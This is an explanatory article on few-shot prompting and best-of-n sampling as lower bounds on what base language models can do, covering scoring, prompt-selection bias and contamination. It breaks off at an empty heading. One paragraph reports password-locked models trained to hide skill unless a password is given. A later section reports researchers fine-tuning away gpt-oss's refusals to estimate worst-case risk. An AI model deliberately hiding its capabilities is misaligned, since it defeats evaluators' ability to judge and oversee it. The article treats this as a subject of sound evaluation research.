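# Few-shot prompting and best-of-n sampling as lower bounds on the skill of base language models

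## What a base model is and how it is scored without training

Few-shot prompting and best-of-n sampling test what a base language model can do without changing the model. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before a question. Best-of-n sampling draws many answers to the same question and keeps the best one. Researchers usually treat a score from either method as a lower bound on the model's skill. They reason that a model that scores 60% on a test with one prompt can do at least that well, and that a better prompt or some further training might reveal more skill. How far the score can be treated as a lower bound depends on what a base model is and on what the score counts.

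### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "so long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Sampling means picking the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Greedy decoding means always picking the most probable token, which gives the same output every time.

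A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how adventurous the sampling is. If the model gives token i the probability p_i, then sampling at temperature τ uses

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example rises to 0.58 and the probability of "that" falls to 0.02; at 2, they are 0.35 and 0.15. As τ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. High temperatures shift probability towards rare tokens, and the text soon becomes incoherent. Lecture notes by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) include a sample from Mistral-7B, a small open model, at temperature 3. It begins with a professor talking into a phone and within two sentences contains the phrase "one half a planet west". At temperature 0, every answer to a given question is the same, so drawing varied answers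 requires a higher temperature and some risk of incoherent text.

The probabilities come from pretraining. A training program runs through billions of tokens of web pages, books and other text. It compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that follows, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to make that token more likely. The result is the base model.

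### What a base model does with a bare question

This procedure treats a question as more text to continue and does not specifically train the model to answer it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) states that GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, was trained to predict the next word of internet text, not to do the task a user has in mind.

The likely continuation of a question is still often an answer. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:". Because the web is full of lists of frequently asked questions, "Charles" is a probable next word, and then "Darwin". But the web also has exam papers and worksheets, where one question follows another, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives such lists as a reason why base models reply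 to questions with more questions. In an example published by OpenAI, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models also commonly repeat the question and add background to it. An evaluator can't tell from any of these responses whether the model could have produced the answer.

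Base models vary a good deal in how often they answer a question rather than just continue the text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 competition mathematics problems with no surrounding text. GPT-4o-mini then classified each response as an attempt at an answer, whether good or bad, or a continuation. The Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, attempted an answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model". They suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included questions joined to their answers. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, describe including question-and-answer and instruction-following data in the second stage of their own pretraining run. The term "base" therefore refers to the point at which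 the developer stopped training, and is only a limited guide to whether the model has already seen anything like the test.

A post-trained model is a base model whose weights a developer has changed, usually so that it responds to requests. Familiar chat assistants are all post-trained. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the developer usually trains the model first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one to the other, and finally on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

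A base model and its chat version can make very similar next-token predictions. Lin and colleagues had the chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, write responses to 1,000 requests, then checked which token the base version would have put next at each position. The two versions agreed on the most probable token at 77.7% of positions. Most disagreements were on stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank", and they were more common near the start of a response. Because the base model was always continuing text that the chat version had already written, this result shows that it can continue a good answer but not that it would have started one.

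### Posing the task

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, set out the terms that most later work uses. In a zero-shot test the prompt contains the question, perhaps with an instruction, and no solved examples. Here is a sum posed that way:

```
Add the two numbers.
457 + 3 =
```

Few-shot prompting puts demonstrations, meaning solved examples of the same task, ahead of the new question:

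```
Add the two numbers.
12 + 5 = 17
230 + 41 = 271
68 + 7 = 75
457 + 3 =
```

Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. Five is a common number now. The demonstrations don't change the model's weights, so they affect its output only while they are in the prompt.

Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of a task. Brown and colleagues put the typical number of examples at thousands to hundreds of thousands. Reinforcement learning (RL) also changes the weights, but it trains on the model's own output. A program samples answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely.

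### Two ways to mark the answer

One way to mark a base model never asks it to write anything. The evaluator supplies several candidate answers and works out how probable the model makes each one as a continuation of the prompt. For a prompt x and a candidate a_i made up of several tokens, the score is a sum of logarithms, one for each token given everything before it:

$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^{\,j} \mid x,\, a_i^{<j})$$

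The candidate with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model in the zero-shot sum above gives "46" a probability of 0.15 as the next token, and "0" a probability of 0.8 after that. The answer 460 then has probability 0.12 and a score of about −2.1. If 450 has probability 0.03 and 463 has 0.01, their scores are about −3.5 and −4.6, so 460 scores highest and the model is marked correct. Now suppose the same model also gives a probability of 0.5 to a row of underscores, because worksheets print a blank there for the answer. Greedy decoding would write the underscores, and an evaluator who marks written answers would record a failure, even though the model's weights are the same.

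Comparing probabilities therefore works even when a model would continue the text instead of answering, but it favours short candidates because every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities. Brown and colleagues usually corrected for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. On three datasets they instead divided the answer's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", because this raised the score on a development set. This second method removes the advantage of phrases that are common whatever the question. Random guessing also scores about 25% on four-option questions, so evaluators often rescale a score y against the chance level b as (y − b)/(1 − b). On that scale 40% becomes 0.2.

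The evaluator can also choose whether to score the full text of each candidate answer or to list the answers in the prompt under the letters A to D and score only the letters. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared such choices by whether scores rose over the course of pretraining, were clearly above chance, and kept models in a stable order. For models with 2 billion parameters, scoring the full text without listing the options won 76% of its comparisons and the lettered form won 20%. For three larger models the figures were 61% and 38%. Their explanation is that small models have not yet learned the lettered format. A low score on lettered questions may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the format more than a lack of knowledge about the subject.

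The other way is to have the model generate an answer and then check it. Brown and colleagues did this for open-ended tasks, scoring answers by exact match with the reference answer or by a measure of overlap with it. Checking is harder with a base model because it has not been explicitly trained to follow a requested format. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) therefore passes each output to a second, very small model that only extracts the final answer. The second model never receives the question, to keep it from biasing the result. Some method of extracting answers is hard to avoid, and a poor one lowers the base model's score by missing correct answers it produced.

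Compute and access often determine which method an evaluator uses. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that scoring a fixed answer takes one run of the network per candidate, whereas writing an answer takes one run per token. A four-option question therefore needs four runs, and a 500-token solution needs 500. Comparing probabilities also requires access to them, which companies that keep their weights private may not give. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions, ranks the options by probability for open models and uses written answers for closed ones, so a comparison between the two groups is partly a comparison between scoring methods. Some tasks, such as repairing a program, require written answers because nobody can list all the candidates.

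### Why anyone measures untuned weights

Developers have the most immediate reason to test a base model, even though hardly anyone uses one as it stands. Pretraining is expensive, and they have to decide what text to train on. Qian and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to train a small model on each candidate dataset and pick the dataset whose model scores best. Developers also test checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, to see whether a run is going well.

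Qin and colleagues object to fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing it, because this adds cost and changes the model under test. They instead had base models continue a written log of a software agent at work, with the first few steps taken from another model's attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, the share of tasks that their own 30-billion-parameter model solved in a single attempt rose from 10.15% at the end of the second stage of pretraining to 27.30% at the end of the third. The third stage was the first to include records of agents at work, but it also trained on longer texts, so the new records may not account for the whole gain. Over the last third of that stage, the score rose 4.35 points, while the developers' average over conventional benchmarks changed by only 0.09.

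Decisions based on benchmark scores can depend on how the scoring is set up. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models, identical except for their training text, under two reasonable-looking setups. One scored the full text of answers and counted how many were right. The other scored answer letters and recorded the probability of the correct one. The setups also differed in how they rescaled and averaged the results. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6, which for six models without ties means they disagreed on 12 of the 15 pairs. The dataset that looked best under the first setup looked worst under the second. Counting right answers is especially insensitive early in training, because a steady rise in the probability of the correct answer doesn't change the score until that answer overtakes the others.

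Outsiders have a different reason to score base models. Anyone can download open weights and train them further, and this can take much less compute than pretraining did. OpenAI estimated that turning GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and said the process "unlocks" abilities that were hard to elicit through prompts. A score at release depends on which prompts were tried, so it may understate what later users can get the model to do.

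A base model can score far below its post-trained version. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, human markers gave DeepSeek V3 Base 2.7% and its post-trained version 40.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, Qin and colleagues report 34.2% for one base model against 49.4% after post-training, and 37.7% against 74.0% for another. Some of the difference may come from the prompts or procedures, which in both studies differed between the base and post-trained versions.

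A release score also doesn't reliably show which of several base models will perform best after further training. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found a weak correlation between base models' accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests and their instruction-tuned versions' scores on HealthBench, which tests open-ended answers to medical questions. The paper's explanation is that the multiple-choice tests measure recall of facts, which is only part of what a good written answer needs.

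## The claim that an elicited score is a lower bound

Whether a score is a lower bound depends on the quantity it is meant to bound. A suitable quantity is skill, defined as the best expected score on a task that any procedure within a stated budget can get from a model's fixed weights. A procedure is everything an evaluator decides before seeing a question, such as the prompt, the temperature, the number of samples and how to choose among them. Researchers call the use of such procedures elicitation.

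Let θ stand for the weights and x for a random question from the task. If r(e, θ, x) is the mark that procedure e earns on x, then the procedure's true score V(e) is its average mark over all such questions, and skill is the largest true score available within budget B:

$$V(e) = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,r(e,\theta,x)\,], \qquad S_B = \max_{e \in E_B} V(e)$$

E_B is the set of procedures that stay within the budget B, and S_B is the maximum of V over that set, so V(e) ≤ S_B for every procedure e in it. Suppose three prompts have true scores of 48%, 55% and 63%. An evaluator who tries only the worst prompt still has a valid lower bound, though a loose one. The 15-point difference between its score and the best prompt's score is an elicitation gap.

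The definition has to include the budget because almost any answer will turn up if someone samples for long enough. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) contrasts a solution that appears once in five attempts with one that appears once in 100,000. Both have some probability under the model, but few users could find the rarer one. A bigger budget never lowers skill, so a score from one sample is also a lower bound on skill with 100 samples, whereas a score from 100 samples may exceed skill with one. The definition excludes fine-tuning because it changes the weights, which avoids having to decide whether the training taught the model something.

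The inequality holds for true scores, but evaluators report measured ones. A measured score is a lower bound only if the answers come from the model and the model has not memorised the test items. The evaluator must also allow for sampling error and must not have chosen the prompt because it scored well on those items.

### Answers that come from the prompt or the selector

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) uses the task of translating single words from French to English to show how a prompt can supply the answers. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, and a good score with it shows that the model knows the words. It would be unreasonable to include a French–English dictionary in the prompt, because a model that knew no French could look up the answers. Greenblatt and colleagues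 offer this as an informal account and know of no rigorous one. Many prompts, such as those with hints, fall between the two cases. A rough check is to give the same prompt to a much weaker model and see whether it scores as well.

In best-of-n sampling, the selector (whatever picks among the samples) can also supply the answer. Suppose a stronger model solves each question itself and keeps whichever sample agrees with its own solution. The score is accurate for the two models together, but it is little evidence of what the weaker one could do for a user without that helper. An answer key is an even more powerful selector, and with enough samples it will also select lucky guesses. Unit tests for a program are easier to defend, since a programmer may well have them anyway, but the evaluator needs to state that the procedure includes them.

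### Memorised test items

Skill is an average over all the questions in a task, and the test items are supposed to be a fair sample of them. If the pretraining text contained the items and their answers, the sample is no longer fair. The model can produce those answers, but its score doesn't carry over to new questions.

Few-shot prompting can reveal that a model has memorized a benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment in which four public base models answered questions from 20 benchmarks and could keep writing afterwards. Some then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, along with the reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example" from the original. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's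 average over the benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. Two of the other models lost about 1.5 points or less, and the third lost 5.0.

However, the adjusted score is a poor estimate of skill. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.66%, which is exactly the six problems out of 164 that hadn't leaked. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ERNIE solved about 86% of the unleaked items, against 91% overall. The model may be good at these tasks, or it may have memorised the remaining items too without reciting them, since an item counted as leaked only if the question and answer matched in full. Too few unleaked items are left to tell from the score which explanation is right.

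Cutting a question short also tests whether a model has memorized it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the wording exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. Strong mathematical ability can't explain correct answers to questions with the last 40% missing, so recall is much more likely to be the cause.

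Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by pretraining small models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to about 10 copies, then jumped to near the maximum at around 100. They fell back to roughly zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers. These models had at most 344 million parameters and almost no mathematical skill to begin with, so everything they gained was recall. A large model might have both recall and skill, and its score on problems with changed numbers would then be the safer lower bound on its skill.

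### Picking the best prompt on the test items

Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts on the same 100 questions, and that every prompt has a true accuracy of exactly 50%. If no other procedure is within budget, skill is 50%. Chance will still spread the measured scores, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best prompt would therefore score about 61%. An evaluator who reported that 61% as a lower bound would be 11 points above the model's skill.

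Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In practice it is usually smaller than in this example, because prompts tend to fail on the same questions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, treat each candidate's error as the sum of a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. An unusually easy set of questions raises every score together, which doesn't affect which candidate wins and averages out over different sets of questions. Only the separate parts make the winner look better than it is. For K prompts with the same true accuracy p, the same standard error σ and a correlation ρ between any two prompts' errors, their model reduces to

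$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \approx p + \kappa_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal draws (1.03 for 4, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50).

If any two of the 50 prompts were both right or both wrong on 85% of the questions, ρ would be 0.7 and the best score would average about 56%. That much agreement is plausible. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and found that two classifiers were both right or both wrong 85% of the time on average. Independent mistakes at the same accuracies would have given 62%. The paper proposes this similarity as one reason why years of testing on the same photographs had produced so little overfitting. Prompts for a single language model all use the same weights, which might make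 their results even more similar, but some prompts cause errors that others don't, for example by breaking the answer format.

Measurements on language models show that the bias persists despite correlation, at least on small test sets. Hu and Tang had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These loops reuse the questions over many rounds, so luck can inflate the score more than in a single comparison of prompts.

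In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts for 11 instruction-tuned models on the mathematics and law sections of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The winning prompt's score on the items used to choose it averaged about 1 to 3 points above their reference value. Some of that difference arises because the reference averages over several prompts instead of using one. Still, a few points can change a conclusion. In mathematics with randomly searched prompts, the winner's score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 21 of 44 cases.

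The same bias arises when someone picks the best of many models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the top score on SWE-bench Verified in a snapshot of 173 models, 79.2%, was 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also showed that the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so quadrupling the test set halves it.

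The winning prompt's score can still be below the model's maximum skill. This happens when some untried prompt is better than the winning one by more than chance raised the winning score, which is possible if some prompts really do work better than others. But the evaluator can't tell from the winning score alone whether this is the case.

### Separate items and a lower confidence limit

The fix is to choose the prompt on one set of items and score it once on another. In the example with 50 equal prompts, the winner would average 50% on 100 new questions, since its luck on the old ones doesn't carry over. The separate items keep the evaluator's choice from biasing the estimate. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this purpose differs from that of the usual split between training and test data. The model can't learn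 the answers during the search because its weights never change.

The remaining source of error is ordinary sampling. Suppose a model gets 62 of 100 new questions right with a prompt chosen in this way. Its true accuracy might be lower, so the evaluator can report a lower confidence limit as the lower bound. The exact one-sided 95% limit is the accuracy at which a score of 62 or more would occur only 5% of the time, about 53% here. This method sets the limit too high at most one time in 20. With 620 right out of 1,000, the limit would be about 59%.

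A confidence limit doesn't correct for a biased choice of prompt. For the lucky 61% in the earlier example, the same calculation gives a lower limit of about 52%, which is still above the true 50%.

When labelled questions are scarce, few can be held back, and a score based on so few is imprecise. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the average bias from their loops' reported gains, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Zhang and colleagues make fuller use of their items by repeatedly splitting them into one part for weighting the prompts and another for scoring them, then averaging the results. With either method, the lower bound applies only to questions like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that a model which correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity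 questions should do about as well on others from that set, but that real tasks don't come from standardised sets.

### Hidden examples in few-shot scores

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) gave the first full statement of the prompt-selection problem in few-shot prompting. Researchers at the time would report a model's performance with, say, five demonstrations, after using a much larger set of labelled examples to choose the prompt's wording. Perez and colleagues called this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the evaluator has only the five examples and must also use them to choose the prompt.

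They tested how much this matters with nine models, ranging from 82 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on recalling facts such as a person's place of birth. For each of 41 kinds of fact, they had about 12 candidate prompts and five labelled examples. They used two methods to choose a prompt. The first, cross-validation, hides each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts it from the other four. The second checks how well the model predicts each example from only those before it. To remove the effect of order, they averaged over all 120 orderings of the five examples.

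Both methods did little better than choosing at random. The prompts they picked scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt as judged on held-out data, and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% by chance. On the smaller models, the researchers also tried increasing the number of examples from five to as many as 40, but saw no clear improvement. Some of the 5 to 7 points may be due to the winner's curse, because the researchers estimated test accuracy from only about 120 examples for each kind of fact.

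Whether the tuned score counts as a lower bound depends on how many labelled examples are available. A researcher who wants to know what a model's weights can do can legitimately tune with thousands of examples, provided that the final score comes from items not used in the tuning. But a user with only five examples may be unable to achieve that score. Perez and colleagues therefore recommended that researchers list every prompt they considered, count all the examples used in any decision, and ideally run the final test just once.

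### What a failure shows

A high score on a valid test means the evaluator has found a procedure that works, and one such procedure is enough to show that the model has the skill. A low score rules out only the procedure that produced it. To show that the model lacks the skill, an evaluator would have to rule out every procedure within the budget. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace of AI evaluation that tests bound capability only from below.

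Barnett and Thiergart give an example. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. Project Naptime then ran the same model in a different scaffold, the software that passes it information and carries out its actions. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. An evaluator who had treated the 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of more than ten.

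Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid skill in models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Anyone without the password would record the weaker model's score, however many questions they asked. This proves that a model can have a large hidden skill, but not that this is common. Greenblatt and colleagues say that only a few natural cases are known.

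Repeated failure is some evidence that a model lacks a skill. If a model fails a question in all of 100 independent samples, its chance of success per sample is probably below 3%. But as Qu notes, no finite number of samples can distinguish a very small probability from zero, and the 3% applies only to the prompt and settings used. A wider search by skilled people gives better evidence but is expensive. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an evaluator running a few long tasks can step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill, such as a CAPTCHA, but can't do so across the hundreds of tasks in a benchmark, so those runs count as failures.

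### When the question calls for an upper bound

Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know the most it could do in the wrong hands. In risk assessment, a capability evaluation is therefore meant to give an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. Few-shot prompting and best-of-n sampling give lower bounds instead.

Evaluators can treat their best score as an upper bound on what an attacker will achieve only if they can argue that they are better at eliciting the dangerous skill than any likely attacker. Barnett and Thiergart think this argument could work in principle for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where evaluators can use methods that outsiders can't, such as fine-tuning, but they doubt that current evaluations meet the standard. Once the weights are public, attackers can fine-tune the model too, and the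 evaluators lose most of their advantage.

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it was about to release the open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the assessment had to cover ways a malicious user might modify the model, which testing only the released version would have missed. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore acted as a well-funded attacker. They used reinforcement learning to stop the larger gpt-oss model from refusing harmful requests, and then to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

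On one set of long biology questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure its knowledge. The fine-tuned version scored above the human experts on the same questions. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Overall, the fine-tuned models remained below o3, an earlier OpenAI model whose weights are private. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that they did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in either field. These findings contributed to the decision to release.

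Wallace and colleagues write that they may have fallen short of the model's maximum because they used small training sets and simple tools. People who download the weights can also apply methods that didn't exist in August 2025. The result is therefore an estimate of the worst case at the time of release, and it depends on how hard OpenAI tried to elicit the model's skill.

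## What worked examples in the prompt do

Worked examples in the prompt nearly tripled GPT-3's score on one test in 2020 and made almost no difference on another. The examples may have shown the model which task to perform or given it information it lacked. The difference affects whether a few-shot score is good evidence of what a base model learned in pretraining.

### GPT-3's gains from demonstrations

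For most tasks, Brown and colleagues built a new prompt for every test question. They typically drew 10 to 100 demonstrations at random from the task's training set, separated them with line breaks and put the test question at the end. More demonstrations were usually but not always better, so when a dataset had a separate development set, they tried several numbers of demonstrations on it and used the best for the test.

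Some of the largest gains came on questions that GPT-3 had to answer from memory. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, it scored 14.4% with no demonstrations, 25.3% with one and 41.5% in the few-shot setting. On TriviaQA, the score rose only from 64.3% zero-shot to 71.2% few-shot. A few random demonstrations are unlikely to contain the answer to a new question, so GPT-3 must have learned most of these facts in pretraining. Brown and colleagues suggest that WebQuestions gained more because its questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text. The zero-shot score on WebQuestions was 27 points below what the same weights could achieve with demonstrations.

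LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The ordinary prompt doesn't indicate that the passage ends with that word, so a language model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues therefore rewrote the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, in which each demonstration was a passage ending in a blank, followed by an arrow and the missing word. With several demonstrations in this layout, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, compared with 76.2% zero-shot in the ordinary layout. With only one, it scored 72.5%, perhaps because the model needed several examples to recognise the pattern. The new layout lowered the score of the smallest model in the GPT-3 family by almost 20 points.

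Demonstrations made little difference on other tests. GPT-3 scored 88.3% without them and 88.6% with them on the original Winograd schemas, which test whether a model can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. On WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 demonstrations, and guessing gives 50%. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, scored 69.6% on WiC after fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings of WiC with GPT-3, and none worked well. They did not fine-tune GPT-3, so their result can't show whether its weights lacked the skill or the prompts failed to elicit it.

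### Recognising a task or learning it

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or recognised tasks it had seen in pretraining, and thought the answer probably varied by task. Translation had to be learned in pretraining, since no prompt could hold enough French to teach it, but using a made-up word after reading its definition looked more like learning from the prompt.

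Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the two possibilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations only to work out which task it faces, then relies on what it learned in pretraining. It needs to see what the inputs and labels look like but not which label goes with which input. For a new input x and demonstrations made up of inputs x_i and labels y_i, this means

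$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The left side of the equation includes the input-label pairs, while the right side includes only the inputs and labels as separate collections. If the equation holds, shuffling the labels among the demonstrations doesn't change the prediction. In task learning the equation fails, because the model learns a rule from the pairs.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the recognition view, describing demonstrations as activating the right part of the knowledge stored in the model's parameters. Pan and colleagues cite a more formal version by Xie and colleagues, who treat the demonstrations as evidence about which hidden concept produced the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially assigns a 1% probability to the text being a list of film reviews with ratings, and that each demonstration is ten times more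 probable if the text is such a list than if it isn't. The odds rise from 1 to 99 at the start to 1,000 to 99, or about 91%, after three demonstrations, and the probability is above 99.8% after five.

If demonstrations only identify a task the model can already do, a few should produce nearly all of the improvement, and wrong labels should do little harm as long as the reviews and the layout are enough to identify the task. If the model is instead learning a rule from the demonstrations, wrong labels should hurt performance and more correct examples should keep improving it.

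### Unscrambling words

Brown and colleagues designed five word puzzles to find out whether GPT-3 could learn from a prompt. In each puzzle, the model had to recover a word from a distorted version of it. The test set was 10,000 common English words, and each few-shot prompt contained 100 demonstrations.

| Distortion | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
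| All but the first and last two letters scrambled | opoepnnt | 8.91% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Letters rotated | lyinevitab | 3.66% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| All but the first and last letter scrambled | criroptuon | 2.28% | 8.62% | 15.1% |
| Word reversed | stcejbo | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.44% |

GPT-3 could rarely solve the puzzles without demonstrations, and such artificial tasks were unlikely to appear in its training text. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning the tasks from the prompt. Its accuracy kept rising between one demonstration and 100, which supports their interpretation, since a single example already makes most of these puzzles clear to a person.

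The zero-shot failures are weaker evidence, because a model may fail when it can't tell what the task is. The web also contains plenty of word games, and GPT-3 had certainly seen the answers, which were all common words. The demonstrations may have supplied the rule, but the vocabulary and spelling needed to apply it came from pretraining. That knowledge matters even when the rule is simple. GPT-3 scored below 1% on reversed words even with 100 examples. Its tokens are often large parts of words, so it has to recover the individual letters before it can rearrange them.

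### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested recognition directly by replacing the labels in the demonstrations with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". The experiments used six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

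Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong, because half of random labels are correct by chance when a task has two classes. With every label wrong, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks. On classification tasks it lost nearly 10% but still did better than with no demonstrations.

Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered the scores of most of the models by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels in the usual way. Listing only the inputs or only the labels was about as bad as giving no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the kind of input, the possible labels and the layout. They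 wrote that their findings suggest language models do not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning is taken strictly to mean picking up which inputs go with which labels.

This conclusion was too strong. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment with newer models and as many demonstrations as would fit. They also recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct label, which can fall a long way without changing the model's choice. When correct labels produced better results than guessing, random labels nearly always lowered that probability. For the largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, this happened on all nine tasks. On three of them, the average log-probability of the correct label fell by about 0.5, which is a drop of about 40% in the typical probability.

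Kossen and colleagues give several reasons why the earlier study missed this. It measured only whether answers were right, used only 16 demonstrations, and included only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. On some of its tasks, models may also have done little better than guessing even with correct labels, which Min and colleagues acknowledge for several of their models in classification. If a model scores no better than chance with correct labels, random labels can't lower its score, so labels look less important than they are.

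Pan and colleagues found the same dependence on size. Across 16 datasets, scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as the researchers added demonstrations, while scores with correct labels kept rising. Even the 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 beat chance by about 10 points with eight randomly labelled examples. This evidence suggests that small models mostly recognise tasks, while large ones can also learn from the input-label pairs.

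### Labels and words with new meanings

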